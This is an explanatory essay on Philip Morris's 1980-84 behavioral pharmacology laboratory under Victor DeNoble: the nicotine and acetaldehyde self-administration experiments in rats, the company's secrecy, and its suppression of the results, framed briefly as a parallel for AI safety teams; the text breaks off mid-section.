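# Philip Morris's 1984 closure of its nicotine research laboratory and what it implies for AI safety teams

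## Philip Morris and the question of nicotine addiction around 1980

From April 1980 to April 1984, the cigarette maker Philip Morris ran a behavioral pharmacology laboratory, which studied how drugs affect the brain and behavior, at its research center in Richmond, Virginia. The psychologist Victor DeNoble built and directed it, and Paul Mele joined him as co-researcher. Their experiments showed that rats will press a lever to give themselves nicotine. Philip Morris made the two men withdraw their main paper, closed the laboratory, and held them to open-ended confidentiality agreements until they testified before Congress in 1994.

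People still discuss the DeNoble laboratory partly because of later court findings about the tobacco industry. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the big tobacco companies had deceived the public for more than fifty years and had "suppressed research," as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The laboratory's history also documents, in unusual detail, a situation that occurs in other industries. A company pays scientists to study the hazards of its own product, then decides whether outsiders learn the results and whether the scientists keep their laboratory. Developers of artificial intelligence now employ internal safety teams to study the risks of their models or how to reduce them, and those teams depend on their employers in much the same way.

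### What the industry said and what its scientists assumed

The tobacco industry publicly called smoking a habit rather than an addiction. Mars and Ling (2008) traced how experts on both sides of tobacco lawsuits defined addiction. They found that US companies all maintained this position until March 1997, when Liggett abandoned it. Philip Morris followed in October 1999. Witnesses for the companies did not deny that quitting could be hard. Sharon Boyse, a psychologist who worked for British American Tobacco, said that dieters also struggle to give up cakes and chocolate, but that she would never call them addicts.

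Philip Morris also said that cigarettes contain nicotine for taste. Its chief executive was still telling Congress this in 1994, according to a speech that Representative Henry Waxman of California read into the Congressional Record (1995) on July 24. But in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, given under oath in the case before Kessler, DeNoble could not recall a single report from the company's nicotine program that mentioned taste. He had read the program's reports back to about 1970 while builders were finishing his laboratory. He testified that all the nicotine work was based on the premise that people smoke mainly for nicotine's rewarding effects on the brain, and that he never heard anyone at the company seriously challenge it.

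DeNoble was speaking two decades later, as a critic of the industry, but the company's own papers mostly support his account. Waxman had many of them printed in the next day's Congressional Record (1995). In the fall of 1969, a research executive told the board of directors that people kept smoking because of "the pharmacological effect of smoke upon the body of the smoker." In 1972 William Dunn, the psychologist who later recruited DeNoble, urged colleagues to think of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine," a remark that Salon quotes in a book excerpt about the laboratory. A 1974 research report, which was sent to the vice president for research, compared the reactions of people who stop smoking to withdrawal from "any number of habituating pharmacological agents."

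There is reason to be cautious about how much these papers prove. Waxman overstated the content of the 1969 talk when he described it as a briefing on the addictive nature of nicotine. The draft does not contain the word "addiction", and the speaker admitted, with some embarrassment, that no scientist alive could explain with facts why people smoke.

Around 1980, government scientists and Philip Morris scientists held roughly the same hypothesis about nicotine, though the company's scientists held it with more conviction. *Behavioral Aspects*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1981 report on smoking, describes nicotine as probably the main source of tobacco's drug appeal and leaves open whether it is the only one. Monkeys and rats had given themselves nicotine in some published studies but not in others. The government scientists published their hypothesis along with the gaps in the evidence,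 while Philip Morris publicly denied the conclusion that guided its own private work.

### Why the word "addiction" mattered

Smokers with lung cancer, or their relatives, had been suing tobacco companies since at least the 1960s. The companies answered that the smoker had chosen to smoke, a defense that works only if the choice was free. In 1980 Paul Knopick, a senior employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, passed on a warning from Philip Morris's legal advisers, who thought addiction was the most potent weapon an opposing lawyer could have. In a memorandum that Mars and Ling quote, he wrote, "We can't defend continued smoking as a 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted.'"

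The other danger was regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, and US law treats a product as a drug if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body. What a cigarette company's scientists believe about nicotine can therefore become evidence of what the company intends. In an internal memo, Dunn asked whether the company really wanted to promote cigarette smoke as a drug. It was one, of course, he wrote, but there were "dangerous FDA implications to having such conceptualization go beyond these walls." The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, reprinted the memo in its compilation *Tobacco Under Oath*.

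Whether the companies' public position was false depended on what "addiction" meant, and the official meaning changed. In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee published *Smoking and Health*, famous for its findings on cancer. The committee classed tobacco as a "habituation" and took its definitions word for word from a 1957 report of the World Health Organization (WHO). Under those definitions, drug addiction involved

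- intoxication,
- an overpowering desire to take the drug and to get it by any means,
- a tendency to increase the dose,
- psychological and physical dependence, and
- harm to society as well as to the user.

Habituation meant a desire without a compulsion, and lacked the intoxication, rising dose and physical withdrawal of addiction. The WHO had made this distinction with drug policy in mind, since addictive drugs came under international controls and habit-forming ones did not. The model for addiction was alcohol and the opiates, which make people visibly drunk or drugged and produce dramatic withdrawal. Smokers did not fit this model. The committee added that its label carried "no implication that the habit may be broken easily," but people who cited the report later tended to omit this qualification.

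The definitions were already being abandoned when the committee used them. Later in 1964 the WHO replaced both terms with "dependence," which required neither intoxication nor tolerance. Mars and Ling point to the pharmacologist Maurice Seevers, who persuaded the committee that it had to follow the WHO's 1957 wording. Seevers had been a paid consultant to the American Tobacco Company. He resigned for the duration of his service on the committee and told the company he would like the job back. Two years earlier he had written that the terms "habituation" and "addiction" could not be salvaged. Another member, Charles LeMaistre, recalled that the rest of the committee thought smoking was addictive in the ordinary sense. Mars and Ling claim only that this is suggestive, and the American Cancer Society, not the industry, had nominated Seevers.

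The WHO's classification of diseases first listed tobacco dependence in 1977, and the American Psychiatric Association added "tobacco dependence" and "tobacco withdrawal" to its diagnostic manual in 1980. The Surgeon General changed position only in 1988, in a report devoted to nicotine addiction. The report used "addiction" and "dependence" as synonyms, named nicotine as the drug responsible, and compared the process to heroin and cocaine addiction.

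During DeNoble's four years at Philip Morris, psychiatrists had already abandoned the old definition of addiction, but the Surgeon General had not yet revised the 1964 position, so a company that wanted to keep saying "habit" could cite it. It also had good reason to find out whether nicotine produced physical withdrawal, because a negative result would help its case under the old definition.

### Five terms from the laboratory

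The scientists in Richmond worked with narrower concepts than addiction. A reinforcer is anything an animal will keep working to obtain, such as food or a drug. Researchers determine whether a drug is a reinforcer with a self-administration test, which James Weeks invented in 1962. They insert a tube into a rat's vein and put the rat in a chamber with two levers, one that does nothing and one that switches on a pump to deliver a dose of the drug. If the rat presses the working lever more and more often, and keeps doing so over time, the drug is a reinforcer. The federal National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) used the same basic procedure to assess a drug's abuse liability, which is the likelihood that people will take it for its rewarding effects.

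The remaining two terms describe effects of repeated use. Tolerance means that the drug's effect weakens, so the user needs more of it for the same result. Physical dependence is a bodily state revealed by withdrawal symptoms when the user stops taking the drug.

None of these is the same as addiction. Rats press levers for food, so lever pressing alone doesn't show that they are addicted. How hard a rat works for a drug is also an unreliable guide to how addictive the drug is in people. DeNoble points out that alcohol is only a weak reinforcer in rats. A hospital patient who takes morphine for pain over several weeks may develop both tolerance and physical dependence, yet never want the drug again. A cocaine user can be badly addicted with little of the bodily withdrawal that opiates cause. Calling someone addicted is a judgment about how they live with a drug. LeMaistre said that his colleagues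 in 1964 used the word to mean an overpowering need that comes before everything else, together with an inability to stop, which lever-pressing experiments don't measure.

The distinction between a reinforcing drug and an addictive one matters for interpreting everything the laboratory produced, because both sides had reasons to blur it. DeNoble wrote memos to senior managers at the time explaining that a drug can be a reinforcer without being addictive, which was convenient for Philip Morris. He made the same point under oath years later, when it was no longer convenient for his side. He testified that self-administration is a hallmark of abuse potential and a sign that the drug has rewarding effects in the brain, but does not by itself establish that the drug is addictive.

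### The nicotine analogue program

Dunn telephoned DeNoble in the winter of 1979. DeNoble was a 29-year-old postdoctoral researcher at the University of Minnesota and an expert on how animals dose themselves with addictive drugs, which he studied with NIDA sponsorship. According to Salon, he first said no, then agreed to visit Richmond, and then asked for a 40 percent raise and $700,000 for a laboratory, terms he must have thought were steep. The company offered to double his salary and let him spend $2 million in the first year.

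Dunn wanted DeNoble for the nicotine analogue program. A nicotine analogue is a slightly altered version of the nicotine molecule that keeps some of nicotine's effects and loses others. Nicotine raises the heart rate and narrows the blood vessels, which together raise blood pressure. Philip Morris was looking for an analogue that would avoid these effects but still act on the brain as nicotine does, above all as a reinforcer. The company could already remove nicotine from tobacco, so in principle it could add the analogue instead and sell a safer cigarette that smokers would still want. DeNoble found this reasoning persuasive. But the benefit would have been only partial because, by Salon's account, most deaths from cigarette-related heart disease were caused by gases in the smoke, which an analogue would not have changed.

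Organic chemists at the research center made the analogues and sent them over for screening. Leo Abood, a biochemist at the University of Rochester and a consultant to the company, tested promising ones on guinea pig intestine, a standard check for likely effects on the heart and blood vessels. The laboratory then tested whether a compound resembled nicotine in the brain. It trained rats to tell an injection of nicotine from one of salt water and observed how they classed the analogue. It also injected the compound into rats' brains and watched for a characteristic collapse that Abood had discovered. The self-administration test measured whether rats would work to get the analogue, which was what mattered commercially. DeNoble estimates that he tested several hundred compounds. One, 2'-methylnicotine, passed the screening, and he recalls that rats took it as if it were nicotine, although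 he has not found that result in the old reports he has seen.

Philip Morris's managers recorded mixed motives for its nicotine research. In his plan for 1979, printed in the Congressional Record, Dunn wrote that his group aimed to understand the reward smokers get from smoking, because this knowledge would "strengthen Philip Morris R&D capability in developing new and improved smoking products." In March 1980 Jim Charles, a research manager, defended the nicotine work both as fundamental research and as "a defensive response" to critics of nicotine, and said it might pay off in the market after 10 to 15 years. The plan for 1981 was the first to include DeNoble's program, and one of his three objectives was to develop evidence that "differentiates nicotine from the classical abuse substances." Dunn added that results from the group as a whole might help defend the company from "legislative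 or litigative harassment."

Philip Morris later said it never used the results in products it sold. Waxman disputed this in *Tobacco and America's Youth* (1995), but his evidence came from studies of nicotine-to-tar ratios in the 1970s, before DeNoble arrived.

In the 1979 plan, Dunn already intended to repeat recent published experiments in which rats gave themselves nicotine, and to check whether the behavior varied with the dose and faded when salt water replaced the drug. He thought the procedure might be a useful animal model of human smoking. DeNoble was therefore studying something his employer had already asked about, since his managers had scheduled the experiment more than a year before they hired him.

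### Chain of command and secrecy

Three or four people worked with DeNoble in the laboratory at any given time, inside a psychology group of about a dozen. He first reported to Dunn, who managed that group. In 1981 the company moved the laboratory into the biochemistry division under Charles. Dunn and Charles both reported to Thomas Osdene, the director of research, and Osdene reported to the vice president for research, first Robert Seligman and then Max Hausermann. Corporate headquarters in New York was above them. DeNoble said he talked with Dunn and Charles daily, met Osdene about once a week, wrote quarterly and annual reports, and briefed senior managers roughly every six weeks. If that is roughly right, the findings cannot have surprised anyone in this chain.

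Almost no information about the animal work reached colleagues outside the project. Dunn and Osdene told DeNoble not to discuss it with them, and for about the first two years he could not present it at the company's research meetings. After that he gave annual talks, on approved subjects only. Staff brought the rats into the building at night or very early in the morning. Only directors, more senior executives and some managers in New York could get copies of his reports. Here too a document supports his memory. In a 1983 memo recommending DeNoble for promotion, Charles noted that the company had restricted much of the paperwork to directors and vice presidents because the assignment was sensitive.

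When public health bodies declared smoking or nicotine addictive, Osdene, Dunn and Charles also asked DeNoble to review the statements as an academic outsider would, leaving out anything he knew from inside the industry. They told him they wanted a reply ready in case someone from the company had to respond in public, and that it must contain no information from the Philip Morris Research Center.

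## What the rat experiments on nicotine found

DeNoble's own self-administration results were among the things he had to leave out of those reviews. He had the test working by August 1981, when he sent Dunn a progress report that mentioned rats "for which nicotine serves as a positive reinforcer." The experiments did not appear in a journal until February 2006, when *Psychopharmacology* published DeNoble and Mele's *Intravenous nicotine self-administration in rats*. The journal had accepted the manuscript twenty years earlier, but the two men withdrew it under pressure from Philip Morris. The data seem to be older still, because the article covers the same three blocking drugs as a section of the laboratory's 1983 annual report. DeNoble had told the court in the racketeering case that no journal had ever published the paper, which was true at the time.

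### Eighteen rats and two levers

DeNoble and Mele kept each rat in the standard two-lever chamber for 24-hour sessions while a circuit counted the presses on both levers. Each infusion contained between 8 and 64 micrograms of nicotine per kilogram of body weight. At 32 micrograms per kilogram, a 300-gram rat would get about 10 micrograms per infusion. *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) described the amounts as similar to what a smoker gets from a cigarette, a comparison that holds only in proportion to body weight.

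DeNoble considered 18 rats a large number for this kind of work, and he used as few as four in some other studies. Each rat served as its own control, meaning that he compared the same animal's behavior under different conditions, such as with nicotine in the pump and then with salt water. This kept differences between rats, such as how lively they were, from distorting the comparison. The method is slow, and some of the laboratory's rats stayed in one experiment for six months to a year. DeNoble recalled that not all 18 rats went through every condition, so some of the comparisons must rest on fewer animals.

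A rat in a chamber will press a lever now and then for no particular reason. Nicotine is also a stimulant, so a rat that has just received some may move about more and hit the lever by accident. DeNoble and Mele reported four results that make these explanations hard to sustain:

- The rats pressed more when the pump held nicotine than when it held salt water.
- They pressed the working lever more than the idle one, whereas a rat that was merely restless should hit both.
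- When the experimenters gave them nicotine for free, they took less for themselves. If nicotine had only made them restless, free nicotine should have led to more pressing.
- The rate of pressing changed systematically with the size of the dose.

### Taking food out of the experiment

DeNoble claimed two advances over earlier work. One was that his rats took nicotine without needing food as an inducement. Other researchers had published at least three studies of nicotine self-administration in rats, but by his account they had used food this way. In one common arrangement, the experimenter gives a hungry rat a pellet at intervals. Rats tend to fill the wait with repetitive activity, such as drinking far more water than they need, and they may press a nicotine lever for the same reason. This makes it hard to know how much of the pressing is for the drug.

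DeNoble got around this by speeding up the pump, so that his rats received the whole dose in 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13. They took it without any food, probably because a faster infusion makes the level of nicotine in the brain rise sooner and more steeply after the rat presses the lever, which makes the effect stronger and easier to connect with the lever. Each puff of a cigarette also sends nicotine to the brain within seconds.

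In 1977 other researchers compared rats' nicotine intake with and without a food schedule, and a year later some of them tested rats that had regained their normal weight. Researchers therefore already knew that food complicated these experiments, and DeNoble added a procedure that worked without it.

### Dose and price

DeNoble testified that when he reduced the dose, the rats pressed more often. Jack Henningfield, a pharmacologist who joined the National Institute on Drug Abuse in 1980, explained this pattern in his testimony for the government, *Written Direct Examination of Jack E. Henningfield, Ph.D*. An animal that gets less of a drug each time takes it more often to make up the difference, as it does with smaller portions of food. Researchers call this compensation.

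Animals rarely compensate fully for a smaller dose. They usually take more infusions, but not enough to make up the difference, so their total intake falls. A rat that takes 20 infusions a day at 64 micrograms per kilogram, for example, would need 160 at 8 micrograms to get the same amount of nicotine. If the dose is small enough, animals cannot keep up at all. When Henningfield and his colleagues diluted alcohol to half a percent in earlier experiments, the animals could not drink enough to feel its effects, and their drinking became unreliable.

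Nicotine followed the same pattern in Richmond. As DeNoble and Mele lowered the dose from 64 to 32, 16 and 8 micrograms, the number of infusions first rose and then fell, and the rats' total daily intake was lower at the smaller doses. DeNoble's summary in court, that smaller doses meant more pressing, is therefore right only for the upper part of the range. Both sides in the trial accepted that smokers do something similar with weak cigarettes, at least to some degree. *Joint Defendants' Written Direct Examination of Peter P. Rowell, Ph.D*, the testimony of the tobacco companies' expert, traced research on this back to the late 1960s, much of it paid for by the industry.

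The experimenters also varied the number of presses required for each dose. When they raised the requirement from one press to six at a dose of 32 micrograms per kilogram, the rats pressed about six times as much and took about the same number of infusions. Beyond six presses, both the pressing and the infusions declined.

DeNoble was referring to this sort of result when he called nicotine a weak reinforcer in rats. They will work for it, but not as hard as for cocaine or amphetamine. This is compatible with the 2006 article's description of nicotine as an "effective reinforcer," because the drug reliably kept the rats pressing when each dose required modest effort.

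DeNoble also said he had not designed the test to find out whether nicotine is addictive. He wanted a cleaner procedure for testing other compounds, and he wanted to know whether rats took nicotine because of its effect on the brain. Press coverage omitted this distinction when Waxman released the manuscript in 1994. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* began by reporting that the company's researchers had concluded in 1983 that nicotine was addictive. Philip Morris denied that its research had found this, and on this narrow point the company was right. Henningfield made a more careful argument at the time, telling the Los Angeles Times that with these results, the burden would be on the company to show why nicotine should not be classed as habit-forming or addictive.

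### Locating the effect in the brain

The second advance DeNoble claimed was evidence that the rats pressed the lever because of nicotine's effects on the brain. Nicotine also acts on nerves elsewhere in the body and changes heart rate and blood pressure, so the rats might conceivably have been pressing for some bodily sensation.

DeNoble and Mele injected rats with blocking drugs before a session to test whether they kept taking nicotine because of its effects in the brain or elsewhere in the body. Mecamylamine blocks nicotine's effects in both. The more mecamylamine the rats received, the fewer infusions they took. (In court, DeNoble made the stronger claim that rats given mecamylamine did not self-administer nicotine.) Hexamethonium blocks nicotine's effects on nerves outside the brain but hardly enters the brain. Rats given hexamethonium went on taking nicotine as before, so the effect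 that sustained the behavior had to be in the brain.

This was encouraging for the nicotine analogue program. If rats still wanted nicotine when a drug blocked many of its effects on the body, those effects were not part of the reason they wanted it, and they might want a molecule without those effects just as much.

The third blocking drug was naloxone, which blocks the receptors that heroin and morphine act on. In 1980 other researchers had reported that naloxone reduced cigarette smoking in people, which suggested that nicotine might work partly by releasing the brain's own opioids. However, naloxone had no effect on how much nicotine the rats took. One of DeNoble's objectives for 1981 had been to find evidence distinguishing nicotine from the classical drugs of abuse, and this result would have helped to do so, at least for opiates.

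In separate experiments, the laboratory's researchers injected nicotine directly into rats' brains to find out where it caused the collapse that Abood had discovered. They traced much of the effect to the vestibular nucleus, a region involved in balance. DeNoble said that nobody had found this before and that it was significant because people often feel dizzy when they start smoking.

### Tolerance, and what happened when the nicotine stopped

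Mele designed the laboratory's study of tolerance. He trained rats to press a lever for food and then injected them with nicotine, which at first made them perform badly. As he repeated the injections over several days, the same dose gradually disrupted the rats less, and it took higher doses to disrupt them as much as at first.

Mele wanted to know why the rats became tolerant to nicotine. A rat's body might be adapting to the drug, for example by breaking it down faster. Or the rat might be learning to do its task while drugged, as a regular drinker may learn to walk fairly straight. He and DeNoble concluded that the tolerance was partly physiological and partly behavioral. DeNoble thought Mele's experiment was a very strong demonstration of tolerance to nicotine, though he did not claim that such tolerance was a new discovery.

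The laboratory also ran a few experiments in which rats received nicotine regularly and then stopped getting it, and their behavior didn't change. Charles, in the 1983 memo recommending DeNoble for promotion, called this finding "most important for PM and the industry." He reasoned that rats given high doses for a long time kept pressing their levers steadily after the nicotine stopped, so nicotine lacked the properties of drugs that produce physical dependence. The negative result would help Philip Morris keep calling smoking a habit, and DeNoble recalled that this was the only study the company encouraged him to publish.

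Charles concluded too much from the experiments. They showed that rats did not get worse at one kind of task after the nicotine stopped, but a rat can feel unwell and still press a lever. By the time he wrote, psychiatrists had listed tobacco withdrawal as a human disorder for three years.

Later researchers looked for bodily signs of withdrawal instead. They gave rats that had been taking nicotine a drug called mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects and so brings on any withdrawal at once. Whether signs appear seems to depend on how much access to nicotine the rats have had. *Blockade of nicotine self-administration with nicotinic antagonists in rats* reports none in rats that could take nicotine for one hour a day. Paterson and Markou (2004), in *Prolonged nicotine dependence associated with extended access to nicotine self-administration in rats*, varied the rats' access and did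 find signs. So the Richmond result was probably accurate for what DeNoble measured, but it does not show that nicotine causes no physical dependence, even in rats.

### How new were the findings?

Henningfield and Rowell disagreed about how much this work added to what scientists already knew. In 1994 Henningfield said the withdrawal of the 1983 paper had "set the field back six years at least," until Canadian researchers could do similar work. Other experts told reporters the paper would have been the first and best of its kind, according to Deseret News. Rowell accepted DeNoble's description of the experiments and agreed that the technique was an advance. But he testified that the results only confirmed the published literature, and that no company document he had seen showed any unique knowledge of how nicotine works.

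Both men had reasons to be partial. Rowell had earned about $175,000 from tobacco litigation by the end of 2004 and had testified for the defense in three earlier trials, although he had paid for his own nicotine research with grants from a Kentucky cigarette tax and, later, from the federal government. Henningfield was a government witness who had overlapped with DeNoble as a postdoctoral researcher in Minnesota, and DeNoble had sent him a draft of the paper.

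The published record mostly supports Rowell on the main findings. Several years before the Richmond paper, NIDA's *Cigarette Smoking as a Dependence Process* (1979) included a chapter called "Nicotine Self-Administration in Rats." In 1981 *Science* published an experiment in which squirrel monkeys worked persistently and at high rates for intravenous nicotine. In 1983 researchers published a study comparing nicotine and cocaine self-administration in dogs, and Henningfield and two colleagues reported that cigarette smokers would give themselves intravenous nicotine. On tolerance, Rowell pointed to a British industry research body that had publicly described studies in rats in 1969. Pharmacologists had also been using blocking drugs to study nicotine's effects on behavior since the 1960s.

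But Rowell's argument has two weaknesses. He said it was already well known that nicotine was a weak reinforcer, yet government scientists evidently did not consider the matter settled. *Behavioral Aspects*, a chapter in the Surgeon General's 1981 report, lists nicotine's role as a reinforcer, self-administration by animals, tolerance and physical dependence as research priorities. The DeNoble laboratory was secretly working on all of these at the time. Rowell also gave too little weight to the value of a better method. Earlier animal studies of nicotine had conflicting results, and a better method can help show which of them to believe.

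Rowell also left some of the claims unanswered. When a lawyer asked whether it was new to show that tolerance in rats had both a physiological and a behavioral part, he said no, because others had already demonstrated tolerance. That doesn't address whether showing the two parts was new. He also did not discuss the experiments with blocking drugs in his answers on DeNoble's research, although DeNoble had named them as one of his two advances.

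Henningfield's estimate of a six-year delay is also too simple. The *British Journal of Pharmacology* published another study of nicotine self-administration in rats in 1984, five years before the Canadian study. The Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive in 1988, without either the missing paper or the Canadian study. That conclusion relied on a much broader body of evidence, including research on people. Henningfield had contributed to that effort at NIDA's Addiction Research Center, which recruited him to investigate whether nicotine met the strictest criteria for an addictive drug, using the methods and standards it applied to other drugs.

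Withdrawing the paper probably delayed only the publication of a procedure for getting rats to take nicotine with no food involved, and of a clear experiment showing that they took it for its effect on the brain. Other laboratories went without both. The paper would also have carried unusual weight because Philip Morris had paid for the research. The company might have feared it for that reason, but this has little to do with whether the science was new.

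### Later experiments and a remaining objection

The Canadian study of 1989 is similar enough to DeNoble's work to serve as a check on it. Rats had access to nicotine for limited periods and had to press a lever five times for each dose. The pressing died out when salt water replaced the nicotine. Mecamylamine also reduced the pressing, but hexamethonium did not. The rats responded most at 10 and 30 micrograms per kilogram and less at doses above and below these. This agrees well with the Richmond data, in which infusions must have peaked at 16 or 32 micrograms, the two middle doses. *Blockade of nicotine self-administration with nicotinic antagonists in rats* also describes a curve that rises and falls, with its peak at 30 micrograms.

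The Canadian researchers called the behavior substantial, whereas DeNoble had called nicotine weak. The two descriptions may not conflict, because DeNoble was comparing nicotine with cocaine and amphetamine, while the Canadians were showing that rats would take it reliably, which many people had doubted.

The psychologists Reuven Dar and Hanan Frenk question whether experiments like these show that nicotine is rewarding at all, in animals or in people. They argue, in part, that nicotine makes rats more active, and that a more active rat will press a lever more often whether or not it wants the drug. Common laboratory practice also makes the results harder to interpret. Many researchers underfeed their rats, train them to press for food before switching to nicotine, or turn on a small light with each dose, and rats will do some work for a light alone.

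The Richmond experiment is less open to this objection than many other experiments. The idle lever and the free infusions both tested whether the rats were just restless, and the researchers did not use food to get the rats to take the drug. The results don't settle the question for human smokers, who get nicotine together with the taste, smell and ritual of a cigarette. But the four results together are difficult to explain unless the rats were pressing the lever for nicotine.

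Other researchers have since tested how much hunger contributes. Rats that were both underfed and below their normal weight took the most nicotine, but neither condition was necessary for rats to take it. These rats had first learned to press for food, so the experiment did not rule out the influence of food as fully as DeNoble's had. A dose of 10 micrograms per kilogram did not keep them pressing, though it was one of the two best doses in the Canadian study. Differences like this show how sensitive nicotine experiments are to the details of the procedure.

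Most researchers now accept that rats will work for nicotine, but they still debate how strongly and under what conditions. Nicotine also appears to make other mild rewards more attractive, so a rat that gets a dose and a light together may be working partly for the light. If so, nicotine could be a fairly weak reward by itself, as DeNoble said it was in rats, and still help make smoking very hard to give up.

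## The acetaldehyde experiments the company encouraged

Philip Morris's managers welcomed the results of the laboratory's search for a nicotine substitute and its experiments on acetaldehyde, and asked for more. The laboratory tested acetaldehyde, a compound in cigarette smoke, alone and together with nicotine. This work might help the company's scientists design a different cigarette, whereas evidence that rats work for nicotine mostly confirmed what they already assumed.

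### The most promising analogue

At least two nicotine analogues met the company's criteria, but further tests ruled one out, leaving 2'-methylnicotine. Years later, DeNoble thought he had tested whether rats would self-administer it, "but not a lot."

His August 1981 progress report to Dunn shows that the work had at least begun. He was giving the analogue to rats that already pressed a lever for nicotine, to see whether they would accept it as a replacement, much as a smoker switching to the new cigarette would have to. He also planned to offer it to rats that had never had nicotine, because a compound can be a reinforcer and still fail to satisfy an animal used to something else.

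DeNoble said he told Dunn, Charles and Osdene that the rats took the analogue as they took nicotine, but he gave no doses or numbers of rats. Surprisingly, he could not find a written result, though the whole analogue program was meant to produce such a result. Perhaps he tested too few rats to write it up, or never saw the right report again. The 1981 document supports his memory that the experiment took place, but not his memory of the result.

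The analogue work then slowed, partly because the laboratory had trouble getting enough of the compounds to test.

### Why DeNoble suspected acetaldehyde

In late 1981 DeNoble began looking for other molecules in smoke that might be reinforcers. Acetaldehyde was an obvious candidate because smoke contains almost as much of it as nicotine. It forms when sugars burn, both those naturally in tobacco and those that manufacturers add. *Biologically Active Compounds Present in Tobacco Smoke* (Hong, Teesdale-Spittle and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 0.6 to over 2 milligrams of acetaldehyde per cigarette.

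DeNoble also knew the compound from his earlier research on alcohol, which the body converts into acetaldehyde. In the 1970s some scientists proposed that acetaldehyde reacts in the brain with catecholamines, a group of chemical messengers that includes dopamine and adrenaline, and that the products might explain alcohol addiction. According to DeNoble, nobody ever verified the theory. There is better evidence that acetaldehyde itself can be rewarding, at least in animals. *Role of Acetaldehyde in Mediating the Pharmacological and Behavioral Effects of Alcohol* describes stimulation and reinforcement at lower doses and sedation and aversion at high ones, but the evidence in people is only anecdotal.

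Even if acetaldehyde plays little part in drinking, it might matter more in smoking. After someone drinks, acetaldehyde does not reach the brain quickly because the liver breaks it down into acetic acid. Inhaled acetaldehyde travels from the lungs to the heart and then to the brain, as nicotine does.

### What "more than additive" means

The laboratory tested acetaldehyde in many of the ways it had tested nicotine analogues. Rats trained to recognize nicotine did not respond to acetaldehyde as if it were nicotine, and acetaldehyde did not cause the collapse Abood had discovered. But rats did press a lever to get it, so it seemed to be a reinforcer that did not resemble nicotine.

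The company was more interested in the combination of nicotine and acetaldehyde. In their report for the year to March 1, 1982, DeNoble's group described giving rats low doses of the two compounds. The rats pressed the lever no more for either compound alone than for the plain liquid that carried it, but they pressed more when they got both together. The group called the relationship synergistic and, in the 1983 annual report, "supraadditive," meaning that the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

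In an invented example, a rat presses the lever 10 times in a session for plain liquid, 14 times for a low dose of nicotine and 12 times for a low dose of acetaldehyde. Nicotine adds 4 presses and acetaldehyde adds 2, so an additive model predicts 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 presses for the mixture. If the rat presses 40 times for the mixture, the effect is more than additive. In the result from the 1982 report, neither compound increased pressing on its own, so the model would have predicted no increase for the mixture.

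A result like this does not prove that the two compounds interact in the brain. A drug may do almost nothing below a certain dose and a lot just above it, so doubling a weak dose of nicotine might more than double its effect. If acetaldehyde acted like a little extra nicotine, it could push a rat over that threshold, and the mixture would look synergistic. But acetaldehyde did not act like nicotine in the laboratory's other tests, which counts against this explanation. To be more confident of an interaction, DeNoble and Mele would have needed to test many doses of both compounds, alone and together.

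### The request from New York

DeNoble presented the combination data to corporate officers from New York at a meeting in Richmond in January 1982. By his account, the discussion turned to whether the company could use the most reinforcing ratio of nicotine to acetaldehyde in a product, which it would sell first in South America. Afterward Osdene told him that executives in New York wanted to know whether there was such a ratio.

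The laboratory's preliminary answer was a one-to-one ratio. If DeNoble was right that smoke contains almost as much acetaldehyde as nicotine, many ordinary cigarettes were already close to that. He did not say how much the ratios differed in effect or how many rats he had tested, so it is hard to know whether a manufacturer could have gained anything by adjusting the ratio.

The purpose of the proposed product is also unclear from DeNoble's account of the discussion. A mixture that made a low dose of nicotine more reinforcing might have let the company sell a cigarette with less nicotine, in keeping with the analogue program's aim of sparing the heart and blood vessels. The company could also have used it to make an ordinary cigarette harder to give up.

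DeNoble had commercial ideas of his own. On January 8, 1982, the day after a meeting, probably the one in Richmond, he sent Charles a sketch of a cigarette filter. He thought the design would let the company adjust the amounts of acetaldehyde, nicotine analogues and flavorings, and filter out some of the gases in smoke. Ian Uydess, another Philip Morris scientist, thought it might also reduce the carcinogens that reached the smoker.

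DeNoble said Philip Morris was "very interested and supportive," but the company did not support publishing the work, which it considered highly confidential. At first, the laboratory's staff had to call acetaldehyde "E-44," a number that matches the compound's molecular weight. After DeNoble reported the findings to New York in mid-1983, managers still wanted the research to continue, though by September they were discussing ways to move it out of Richmond.

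DeNoble did not know whether Philip Morris ever used the laboratory's research to change the acetaldehyde or nicotine in a cigarette it sold, or whether anyone developed his filter. This is not strong evidence either way. He might not have heard about a product that used his results, because the company was secretive and he left in 1984.

### Predicting cigarette sales

In June 1982 DeNoble discussed the ratio data with Charles and Frank Ryan, who studied how people smoke and why they choose certain brands. They wondered whether the amounts of nicotine and acetaldehyde in existing cigarettes predicted sales. Ryan ran a computer correlation and found that they did, at "above an 80 percent level of accuracy" as DeNoble remembered it. The meeting notes, dated June 28, give a higher figure: "Data for A + N predict sales at 96% accuracy." DeNoble agreed that this was consistent with his recollection.

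Neither figure means much unless the reader knows what Ryan measured. "Accuracy" could mean a correlation coefficient, the share of the variation in sales that the two compounds accounted for, or how often Ryan identified the better-selling of two brands. It also matters how many brands he used, and whether he predicted the sales of brands he had not used to build the formula. With few brands, a formula based on two measurements can fit their sales closely and still predict the sales of other brands badly.

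Even a reliable prediction would not show that smokers bought these brands because of the two compounds. A cigarette that delivers more nicotine and acetaldehyde may also deliver more tar and flavor, which may matter to smokers. Advertising and price affect sales too. Sales could also influence composition, because manufacturers may imitate cigarettes that are already popular.

The correlation could reasonably have encouraged the company to look further. If the combination affected smokers as it did rats, the amounts of the two compounds should have some relation to sales, and Ryan's finding was compatible with that. To test this properly, the company would have had to make cigarettes that differed only in acetaldehyde and compare how people smoked them. DeNoble said only that the analysis lent "anecdotal credibility" to the laboratory's research.

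### Reinforcement without withdrawal

Rowell, the tobacco companies' expert, did not dispute that acetaldehyde seemed to boost nicotine's reinforcing effect in these experiments. He objected that DeNoble and Mele had seen no withdrawal symptoms when they stopped giving rats the combination. He argued that reinforcement alone is not dependence, so the finding, "even if confirmed," would not indicate that the mixture caused dependence, or that it caused more dependence than nicotine alone.

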